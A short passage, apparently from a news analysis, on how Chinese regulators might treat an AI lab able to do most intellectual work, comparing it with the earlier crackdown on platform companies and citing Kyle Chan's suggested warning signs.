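That could change if a lab built systems able to do most intellectual work. Its owner might then have more influence over jobs, public opinion and security than Ma had. Kyle Chan suggests watching for a state takeover of private companies' data centres, or a turn against open-source models. Neither had happened by late 2026, and the proposed export rules would grant open-source releases automatic licences. But regulators also tolerated the platform companies for years before late 2020, so their tolerance of AI labs is a poor guide to how they would treat a much more powerful one.
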